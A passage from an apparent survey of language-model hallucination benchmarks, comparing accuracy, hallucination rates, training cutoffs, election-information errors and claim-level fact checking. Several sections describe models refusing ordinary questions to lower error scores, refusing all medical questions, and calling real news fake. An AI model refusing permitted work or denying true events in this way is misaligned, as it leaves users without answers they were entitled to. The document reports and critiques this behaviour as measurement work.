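Subtracting the index from the accuracy, in percentage points, gives the share of all questions that a model got wrong. When Jackson and colleagues published the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with an accuracy of 36% and an index of 4.8, so it was wrong on about 31% of questions. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, so it was wrong on about 24%. The table shows what this means for 100 questions:

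| | Claude 4.1 Opus | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 67 |
| Wrong | 31 | 24 |
| Declined or partially correct | 33 | 9 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 31% | 24% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 49% | 73% |

Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers but had a much higher hallucination rate. A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that Anthropic's models had become less reliable.

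The hallucination rate can rise even if a model's guessing doesn't change. Suppose Claude 4.1 Opus had learned the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline and had behaved as before on the rest. It would still give 31 wrong answers, but out of 44 misses instead of 64, so its hallucination rate would rise from 49% to 70%.

The share of all questions answered wrongly can also mislead, because a model can lower it by answering more questions correctly or by declining more of them. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models to describe real people, places and things. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a description that matched the subject 38.8% of the time, but Llama's descriptions were wrong for 30.0% of subjects and Gemma's for 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often.

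Declining to answer also has a drawback. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in the same test. A model that declined every question in AA-Omniscience would get an index of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

### The leading models in late 2026

The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. The table compares the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, with earlier leaders from the 2025 paper and two older Artificial Analysis leaderboards, one of which includes GPT-5.5. The last two columns are approximate because most of their values come from rounded scores.

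| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got almost the same share of questions right as Gemini 3 Pro but gave only slightly more than half as many wrong answers, so a developer can substantially reduce wrong answers without adding knowledge. Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 on both measures, and on a harder set of questions. But when Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

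Google's Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 4%. Its index is no higher than 64, the third-best score, so it answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. It was therefore wrong on fewer than 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2, but left many more without a full answer.

LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, comes next after Gemini 4, with a hallucination rate of 8%. Such a small model can't hold many specialised facts, so it probably declines to answer almost every question. Someone choosing a model by hallucination rate alone could end up with one with very little knowledge.

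Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) shows the same trade-off between knowledge and caution on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, and its hallucination rate was 6% higher. If these are percentage points, Opus 5 attempted about 17 more questions in every 100, getting 11 more right and 6 more wrong.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so the extra attempts raised the score by 5. Kalai and colleagues would set the penalty at 3 points for a required confidence of 75%, and the extra attempts would then have lowered the score by 7.

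Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a similar change. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 (an index of 57) was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, yet Fable 5.1 scored only 43 on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Fable's safeguards route some questions to a weaker Claude model, which may explain part of the difference. The developer and Artificial Analysis may also have used different prompts or graders, so scores from a developer's report and an outside leaderboard are not directly comparable.

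Scores on simpler questions have also risen. *SimpleQA Verified* is a version of OpenAI's SimpleQA that Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced to 1,000 questions after finding wrong answers in the key, repeated questions and an uneven mix of topics. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on it rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Another closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, is part of Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and answered 64.3% of the rest correctly, while its o3 declined 1.9% and answered 58.2% of the rest correctly. Over all questions, o3 was therefore right slightly more often (57% against 56%) but wrong much more often (41% against 31%).

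None of these benchmarks fairly samples rarely covered topics. Google's researchers chose questions that many users had shown interest in, kept the ones that were difficult for models, and required that Wikipedia contain each answer. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer and used several companies' models to check that the questions were hard enough. The resulting error rates are therefore higher than a user would see on ordinary questions. They also can't show how errors change with rarity without a measure of how often each fact appears in text.

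### Names of things that do not exist

Testers can make up a subject to be certain that a model has no information about it. Any description the model gives is then invented, and the only good answer is that it doesn't recognise the name.

For one test in *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues mixed parts of real names to make names for animals, bacteria, medicines and other things that do not exist. Llama 3.1 405B treated these names as real 11.5% of the time, the lowest average among the models. Llama 3.3 70B, a later model from the same company, did so 66.9% of the time and was especially likely to treat invented animals and bacteria as real.

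Google's Gemma models accepted none of the invented medicines, but only because they refused to give any medical advice. A model can therefore get a low score on this kind of test by refusing questions in general.

*PhantomBench* (2026) found evidence that models commonly describe concepts that don't exist. Across its six main models, all open, the rate of invention ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that more often declined to describe invented concepts also tended to decline more often when the concept was real, so some of their success came from caution rather than an ability to tell real names from invented ones.

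The wording of the question mattered too. The models invented an answer 33.4% of the time when the researchers asked what a concept meant, and wrongly accepted the concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Asking what something means assumes that it exists, and models often accept that assumption. Someone who meets an unfamiliar term would do better to ask first whether it is real, although the answer may still be wrong.

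These models are older and mostly small, and the rates for current leading models are probably lower.

### Unknown and half-known subjects

The research on model internals suggested that a familiar name can switch off a model's refusal to answer. If so, models that have learned to refuse should invent more about subjects their training data only partly covers than about subjects it doesn't cover at all.

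Llama 3.1 8B appears in both *PhantomBench* and *KGHaluBench*, which allows a rough comparison. It gave a false answer about invented concepts 7.3% of the time. For real subjects, it failed to give a matching description 61.2% of the time, which includes giving a wrong description (30.0%) and declining to give one (31.2%). The 7.3% should be compared with the 30.0%, because an invented concept has no correct description.

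The Gemma models show a smaller difference in the same direction. Gemma 3 gave a false answer for 73% of invented concepts. When the older Gemma 2 9B failed to describe a real subject correctly, it gave a wrong description about 96% of the time.

Both comparisons are weak evidence that partial familiarity with a subject makes models more likely to invent facts about it. The two tests used different questions and graders, and the Gemma comparison involves two generations of model. Some of the real subjects that a model failed to describe must also have been absent from its training data. A better test would use the same kind of question throughout and sort real subjects by how many other facts about them the model gets right.

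Language models typically have only partial information about people with a modest public profile. The researcher Martin Monperrus asked many models about himself and checked the answers. GPT-5.1 got two facts wrong, while Claude Opus 4.5 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano got none wrong. Qwen3-235B gave no biographical information, only the answer that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts that answer as correct but calls the lack of information a different kind of failure.

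His results concern one person, and counting errors favours models that give few details. Still, they illustrate the options when a model has learned only a little about someone. It can give those details, add others that sound right, or treat the person as unknown.

### Languages

A subject can have plenty of coverage in one language and almost none in others. Google's ECLeKTic dataset tests models in 12 languages with questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the researchers collected them. For most of the 12 languages, a model could not have learned the answer from Wikipedia in that language, so it has to use what it learned in the article's language.

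*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, answered 12.1% of these questions incorrectly. That was the lowest share among the models Anthropic compared. The model often expressed uncertainty instead of giving an answer, which partly explains the low figure.

The 12.1% is an average over all the languages, so it doesn't show whether the model did worse outside the language of the original article. A test of this would compare answers to the same question in the original language and in the others, and count wrong answers separately from refusals. If a model answered correctly in Finnish but invented an answer in Hindi, it had learned the fact but failed to use it in Hindi. If it failed in both, it may never have learned the fact.

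### Rare, recent or written about in one language

Rare subjects tend to differ from popular ones in other ways. Many are recent, so people have had little time to write about them, and many are local, with most of their coverage in one language. If a model invents details about a new regional museum, the cause could be the small number of documents about it, a knowledge cutoff before the museum opened, or a failure to carry facts between languages.

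Some of the benchmarks largely rule out the training cutoff as a cause of errors. Jackson and colleagues estimated when the information needed for each question first became public, and fewer than 2% of the questions with a clear date were from 2025. Most of the errors that models made in November 2025 must therefore have other causes. FACTS Parametric uses only facts that don't change or questions that specify a date. Recency can still matter well before the cutoff, because a fact from a few months earlier appears in fewer documents than it eventually will.

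The legal results suggest that a subject's age affects error rates even when the subject is prominent. Dahl and colleagues found that errors were most common for the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases. Commentary on the newest cases may not have had time to accumulate, and people may seldom discuss the oldest ones today.

The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues is the best evidence that the number of documents matters in its own right. The questions were the same before and after the deletion, so their difficulty, their language and the dates of the facts did not change. The experiment shows that a model loses facts when the documents containing them are removed from its training data. However, it used one small model and common trivia, and it measured only correct answers, so it does not show whether the model then declines to answer or invents an answer.

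## Tests of dates and of events after the training cutoff

A model can misdate an event even when its training data describe it many times. It can also give a wrong answer about an event that happened after those data end. The model had no chance to learn about the later event, so the main question is whether it abstains, gives an outdated answer or makes something up.

### Dating events in the training data

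A model can often guess part of a date. For example, a model that has learned that Benedict XVI was born in April 1927 can work out from the news item "Former Pope Benedict XVI dies at the age of 95" that he died in 2022 or 2023. Nothing in the item indicates the day, 31 December, which is close to arbitrary.

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) asked six models, all now old, to date 3,000 events at each level of precision. It took major events between 1750 and 2023 from Wikipedia's pages on individual years and excluded descriptions that mentioned a year.

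| Model | Right day | Right year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 24.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 70.5% |
| Jamba 1.5 52B | 36.0% | 75.4% |
| Command R+ 104B | 38.7% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4 | 56.3% | 77.0% |

Someone who knows the year and guesses the day will be right about once in 365 tries. Llama gave the right day about a quarter as often as the right year, and GPT-4 nearly three quarters as often, so both had memorised many exact dates. The models also differed much more on days than on years, as one would expect if a model can sometimes guess the year but has to remember the day.

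The results for months are less trustworthy. Qwen and Jamba gave the right month less often than the right day, which makes little sense if the events were comparable. Many models did not use the requested date format, and the researchers had to write their own program to match dates, so some answers marked wrong may be matching errors.

Wallat and colleagues plotted the size of the errors only for Llama. Most of its wrong years were fairly close to the true one, but some were far off, the worst by more than 300 years. The wrong years were more often too late than too early.

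Every event in this test was important enough to appear on one of Wikipedia's year pages, so accuracy is probably lower for obscure events. A second test by the same researchers gives weak support for this. They asked about people in Wikidata, for example which team a footballer played for in a given year, then reversed the question and asked for the period. GPT-4 answered 31.4% of the original questions correctly, and 16.5% correctly in both directions. Obscurity isn't the only difficulty, because the reversed questions require both the start and end of a period.

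Models were surprisingly poor at putting events in order. GPT-4 could say which of two events came first 87% of the time if they were 100 years apart, but only 57% of the time if they were one year apart. Since it gave the right year for 77% of events, it should have had both years right for about 59% of pairs. Guessing on the rest would have brought it to about 80%. Apparently GPT-4 often failed to use dates that it could have given if asked for them directly. (The published scores for Gemma, Qwen and Jamba are each identical at distances of 1, 10 and 100 years, which looks like a mistake in the table.)

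A model may also give the same answer regardless of the date in a question. A small Mistral model correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, but it also named him for 1970, 1995 and 2010. All of these years were long past when the model was trained, so the training cutoff does not explain the errors, even though they resemble stale answers.

### Why the cutoff is not sharp

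Developers usually state a single cutoff date, but a model's knowledge of the period just before that date tends to be less complete, partly because people keep writing about an event for years. If a model's training data end in June, they contain the first reports of something that happened in May, but not the later analysis, encyclopedia articles, and reports on court cases and anniversaries.

Old web pages are another reason. *Dated Data* (2024), an early study of this problem, distinguishes the cutoff that a developer reports from the *effective cutoff*, the date when a model's knowledge of a particular resource, such as Wikipedia or the tax code, ends. It estimates the effective cutoff by measuring how well a model predicts versions of the same text from different dates. For many models, especially those that were new at the time, the effective cutoff was far from the reported one.

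The study traces the mismatch to two faults in the training data. Each new release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, contains a lot of old material. Developers' attempts to remove repeated copies of a page can also leave outdated versions in. In the study's example, someone asks a model with a reported cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, without realising that its information on the tax code stops in 2022.

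A newer method estimates a model's training cutoff from grammar alone. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave base models openings such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there" and looked at the next word. If "was" and "were" are more likely, the model is treating the year as past. The estimated cutoff is the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" becomes more likely. Across 13 open models with known cutoffs, the estimate was off by 10 months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the method in *Dated Data*.

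The older method dates a model's knowledge of one resource, so the comparison is not entirely fair to it. If a model's training data run to 2023 but its Wikipedia pages are mostly from 2019, then 2019 is the useful date for someone asking about those pages. Grammar gives a better estimate of when the data end, but it doesn't show how recent the model's knowledge of tax law is.

Both methods need access to a model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. They chose questions that nobody could reliably have answered before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. They had a second model score each answer from 0 to 2, then used a statistical procedure to look for dates when the average score dropped.

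| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Dates at which scores dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Grok 4 did well up to its stated cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lost most of its accuracy ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024, so it did fairly well on 2023 and 2024, but worse than on earlier years.

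Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops went through separate phases of training. But Kimi K2 and two Mistral models also had their first drop in February 2023, within a week of those of Claude and Gemma. Four companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same week. A shared cause is more plausible, such as harder questions from that point on or a change in the web data that all four companies used.

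Asking a model for its own cutoff is no more reliable. Grok 4's answer was November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021, two years before that model's scores dropped.

The stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers don't guarantee that a model has seen nothing after that date. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowledge of any event from November onward, but the paper argues, with an example, that a model's real cutoff can be up to a few months later than the stated one. GPT-4o's score in *LLMLagBench* also drops at the end of October 2023, and it refused 99% of the questions from then on. The drop may mark the date from which GPT-4o was trained to refuse questions, rather than the end of its training data.

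Researchers can compare old and new events without using the months around the training cutoff, when it is unclear which events a model has learned about. *FutureBench* (2026) leaves a six-month gap between its 1,827 questions about events up to April 2024 and its 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026. It also first tests whether the model can answer each older question without supporting text, instead of assuming so from the date.

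### Possible answers about later events

Researchers need to separate several kinds of answer to questions about matters after the cutoff. The 2024 Summer Olympics in Paris can illustrate all of them, for a model with a cutoff of September 2023 and no search tool:

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Stale answer | The latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo in 2021 |
| Denial of a true event | The Paris Games have not taken place |
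| Invention | A made-up winning time for the 100 metres in Paris |
| Abstention | The model replies that it does not know who won |
| Correct inference | The 2024 Games took place in Paris, which was the host city planned years earlier |

Only the invented time is a fabrication. A user can often avoid a stale answer by asking for the date of the information. A denial may mislead people more than an abstention, because it presents a gap in the training data as a fact about the world.

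A model that infers an answer correctly can seem to know more than it does. Pęzik and colleagues therefore excluded questions that anyone could answer in advance, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

### How often models abstain or guess

Pęzik and colleagues told each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They counted refusals separately from scores. After the last drop in each model's score, refusal rates ranged from 13% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 99% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

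Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how many questions received a wrong answer. The smallest Gemma model averaged 0.14 points per question after its cutoff. Since a correct answer earns two points and a partly correct one earns one, between 7% and 14% of questions must have earned something. The model refused 13%, so the remaining 73–80% received a wrong answer. The same calculation for four models gives:

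| Model | Refused after the last drop | Average score (out of 2) | Wrong answers, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 0.05 | 0–2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.1% | 0.13 | 41–47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2% | 0.19 | 49–58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.6% | 0.14 | 73–80% |

Their scores show that none of these models had learned much about the events, yet the share of wrong answers ranges from almost none to about three quarters. Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain the differences, but post-training probably does. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 29% of questions about the period it knew best, so its low rate of wrong answers came partly from general caution.

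These are 2025 models, and the instruction to abstain probably reduced their guessing. Most of the wrong answers were probably inventions, since the questions asked about details of new events, for which no older answer existed. But the scores don't separate inventions from stale answers, and the researchers' count of refusals includes evasive replies, so some denials may be counted as either wrong answers or refusals.

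Questions about who holds an office are better for identifying outdated answers, because databases record the earlier holders. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares each answer with the full list of holders in Wikidata. The answer may match the present holder, a different recorded holder, or nobody on the list. The last group can include real holders as well as invented ones, because Wikidata's lists have gaps and the matching program can miss alternative spellings.

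Amended laws allow a similar check. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) used a program to pick provisions of German statutes that changed after the models' cutoffs, confirm that the change affected something substantive, such as a deadline or an amount, and write a case whose outcome depends on the new version. Because the old version is known, an examiner can tell whether a wrong answer follows the old law. Earlier tests of code similarly separated outdated library calls from invented ones, and the outdated calls were more common.

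Outdated answers are easiest to miss when the question isn't about a date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers required action. The model answered from older, less protective American standards and didn't warn that its information might be out of date. The European Union had set a limit at that level in February 2024, after the model's likely cutoff.

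### What year a model takes it to be

A language model has no clock, so it must get the date from the text it is given or guess it from its training data. Most text about a year appears during that year or later, so the training data underrepresents the most recent period and a naive guess will be too early.

van Adrichem and colleagues found this in OLMo 2, a family of open models with data up to 2023. Before post-training, the models' average answer for the current year was between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model and the stage of training, with little confidence in any one year. After fine-tuning on instructions and responses, both models they tested consistently answered 2023. That was the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data, and it would still be their answer today unless someone gave them the date.

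Developers commonly supply the current date in the *system prompt*, a block of instructions placed before the user's first message. This works for direct questions. When the researchers put a year in the system prompt, models gave it as the current year 94.6% of the time, across 351 different years. But in the grammar test, the point where models switched from "was" to "will" moved to the new year only 1.7% of the time. A model can therefore state the right year and still tend to write about last year as if it were in the future.

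Models also have trouble with relative dates. Wallat and colleagues replaced years with phrases such as "17 years ago", counting back from what each model gave as the current year. The models still lost between 28% and 50% of their correct answers. One model's answers placed the footballer Bernardo Corradi at Fiorentina in 2006 and at Inter Milan "17 years ago", though both questions referred to the same year. Users get better answers by writing the year. Adding it to the start of questions that had no date raised GPT-4's accuracy from 28% to 44%.

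Some models have rejected the correct date. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, the deep-learning researcher, reported that Gemini 3 kept giving the year as 2024 and called the news articles he showed it fakes. He had left its search tool off, and it gave the correct date once he turned search on. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite his report, and another by the programmer Simon Willison, as cases of models refusing too much because they get the date wrong.

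An odd date in the system prompt can also make a model refuse questions that have nothing to do with time. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, refused ordinary test questions when given certain dates outside its normal range. Six of 25 refusals mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff, and in one the model gave the reason "as my knowledge stopped in 1963". The problem almost disappeared with plausible dates, so it matters more to people who run tests than to ordinary users.

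### Events that did not happen

A user may also ask about a recent event that never took place. Without search, a model cannot tell such an event from a real one after its cutoff, because its training data contain neither. "I have no record of that" is a good answer in both cases, while "That did not happen" is wrong if the event was real. *AbstentionBench* (2025) lists questions with a false premise and questions about events after training as two separate situations in which a model should abstain.

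Tests with invented events show how models handle a false premise. *PhantomBench* asks for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", which never happened. Gemma 3 12B gave a town in New York and an alternative name for the disaster. Qwen 3 8B answered that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name. Mistral 7B first replied that the crash was not widely known, then invented a collision, with a date, involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

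Because of replies like Mistral's, a model's abstention rate can overstate how often it avoids inventing facts. The researchers read 64 answers that their test had classified as abstaining and found that 23 of them went on to make specific claims about related things. In 11 of those 23, at least one of the claims was false or referred to something that doesn't exist.

Models with search resist false premises fairly well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found in an August 2026 test that chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models leading questions about American election controversies and found that none endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave ambiguous answers in 22% and 18% of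 cases, respectively. A chatbot that fails to debunk a false story may therefore have given an ambiguous answer rather than repeated the story.

### Voting rules in chatbots that search

Search should remove most stale answers, but Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model may not recognise that a question depends on the date, or that its search may return incomplete results. The web also keeps old pages alongside new ones. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tests how models handle this by giving them several documents with conflicting values for the same fact, in no particular order, and asking for the latest value that still holds.

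Voting rules are a good test of search, because deadlines change with each election and official sites publish the right answers. de la Fuente and colleagues, who work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, asked six models 15 voter questions about each of ten American states in June 2026. Web search was on. Analysts compared each answer with official sources and used separate categories for outdated and otherwise inaccurate answers:

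| Answers to voters' questions in English | Share |
|---|---|
| Accurate, specific and complete | 71% |
| Correct at the core but incomplete or unclear | 16% |
| Outdated | 6% |
| Inaccurate for another reason | 6% |

Outdated answers were about as common as all other false answers together. About 30 of the roughly 54 outdated answers in the test came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which based 20% of its answers on past election cycles. The other five models averaged about 3%.

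The 6% of answers that were inaccurate include made-up requirements, deadlines and contacts, but also real rules that a model stated too broadly, so this figure isn't a rate of invention either. Some errors are hard to classify. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, when it was 3 November. The previous year's elections were on 4 November, so the model may have reused that date.

The researchers chose states that had recently changed their rules, where outdated answers are most likely, so the rates are probably higher than the national average. Because they asked each question only once, small differences between models mean little.

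The best-known test of this kind is a study of seven chatbots, which NPR reported in November 2026 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it from Dewey Square Group, a consultancy. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The study covered 63 close races and took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

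In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), the nonprofit's founder reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained false or outdated information, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each chatbot gave a similar number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

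Among other errors, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story. Anthropic objected that part of the study had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared that interface's answers with the website's and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

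The 13.9% counts outdated answers together with every other kind of error, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots invented a voting rule. It is close to the 12% of outdated and inaccurate answers that de la Fuente and colleagues found. ChatGPT did better than Claude in both tests. Neither study repeated its questions with search off, so we can't tell how many errors search prevented.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a third test, in which the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Gardner reports clear factual errors in only 5.1% of answers across all the questions in her group's study, which also covered candidates and their policies. The sevenfold gap between such similar measures suggests that the questions, or what the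 graders counted as an error, differed greatly.

Both studies that also used Spanish found worse results in it than in English. De la Fuente and colleagues found more outdated and inaccurate answers, 18% in Spanish compared with 12% in English. Gardner found mainly more missing answers. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

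One remedy is to give the model maintained data instead of relying on search results. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now drew on registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with election officials and monitors changes. Gardner's report came out six days later, so its October sample probably reflects little of the change. Chatbots could also send people to the official source. The States United Democracy Center (2026) found that chatbots named the state's election website in less than half of nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026.

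### News answers

European public broadcasters have run the main tests of chatbots on general news. They published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a joint study with the BBC, in October 2025. It found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and problems with sourcing in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

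The 45% can include answers with no false statements, because an answer that gives no source has a sourcing problem even if everything in it is true. People sometimes misquote the figure as the share of answers that were false. If the 31% is part of the 45%, 14% of answers had a significant problem but no sourcing problem. The 14% isn't the error rate either, because an answer with bad sourcing can also be wrong. The two percentages show that chatbots often failed the broadcasters' standards for news, but they don't measure how often chatbots invented an event or repeated old news as current.

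## Which statements in a long answer turn out false

A test that asks only for citations, or only for dates, measures the error rate for that kind of output but not for the rest of an answer. To compare kinds of statement, researchers have to split ordinary answers into single claims, check each one against a source, and sort the failures by kind.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for later work with *FActScore*. They asked three systems, all now obsolete, for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each, and a second group checked whether English Wikipedia supported each fact. Whole sentences are too coarse for this check, since ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported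 facts.

A system's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, leaving out biographies it declined to write:

| Share of facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI (with search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (the FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Not supported | 43% | 32% | 12% |
| Irrelevant to the person | 14% | 10% | 16% |

Some of the statements that don't count toward the score are irrelevant rather than false. For PerplexityAI, more than half of them were irrelevant, and many of those were copied from search results.

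A statement labelled "not supported" isn't always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that 20 conflicted with Wikipedia, in some cases only because the person's page didn't mention something it would be expected to mention. Of the rest, five were opinions, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one repeated an error in Wikipedia.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Later parts of a biography also scored lower than earlier parts. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies open with widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

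### How the splitting and the judge change the rate

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect of splitting with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. The sentence is half right if it is split into four claims, but entirely wrong if it is split into "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic".

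Researchers applied several methods of splitting text into claims to the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected. The average number of valid claims per biography ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 depending on the method, and the same texts received different FActScores. A splitting program can also add a claim that the text never made, and the error is then attributed to the model that wrote the text.

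A piece as small as "He resigned in May" can't be checked without knowing who resigned and in which year. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither very large nor very small pieces are ideal, since the smallest lose the context a checker needs.

Which claims count as false also depends on the judge. In *HalluHard* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues compared three automatic judges with two human annotators on about 120 claims from answers to research questions. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The best judge agreed with them 87.9% of the time, and SAFE, an older and widely used judge, agreed 81.8% of the time. SAFE reads only the snippets that a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence is deep inside a paper. Many of the other disagreements were about strictness, such as whether a source must use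 the same terms as the claim.

### Errors sorted by kind

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, made the best-known early attempt to sort errors in free text. They collected 600 answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, all now obsolete, to 200 varied requests. Trained students marked each error and assigned it to one of six kinds, shown here with examples about the footballer Lionel Messi:

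| Kind | Example | Share of the larger Llama's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | Messi's birthday given as 12 June instead of 24 June | 55.7% |
| Wrong relation | Messi "acquired" the club PSG | 2.8% |
| Whole sentence contradicted | Messi was never captain of Argentina | 19.9% |
| Invented | Messi's famous "airplane kick" | 9.5% |
| Subjective | Messi is the best player in the world | 5.8% |
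| Unverifiable | Messi enjoys singing to his family | 6.3% |

Wrong entities made up 48.3% of the errors across the three models, and inventions 14.1%. In these answers, the models more often gave a wrong detail about something real than described something that doesn't exist. Inventions made up 14.2% of ChatGPT's errors and 17.4% of the smaller Llama's.

These are shares of the errors, not error rates, and a reader deciding which statements to distrust needs the rates. Suppose an answer contains 80 claims that depend on a name or date, of which 8 are wrong, and 20 other claims, of which 4 are wrong. Names and dates then account for two thirds of the errors, but the other claims are wrong twice as often. Mishra and colleagues didn't count the correct claims of each kind, so we can't tell from their figures whether names or dates are especially unreliable. Their "entity" category also combines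 names, places, numbers and dates.

Sorting errors by type is uncertain. Two annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3% on its exact kind. Automatic sorting has the same weakness. *FRED* (2025) reports that, on data from this project, OpenAI's o3 scored 89.7 out of 100 at detecting errors of any kind and 67.2 at identifying wrong entities.

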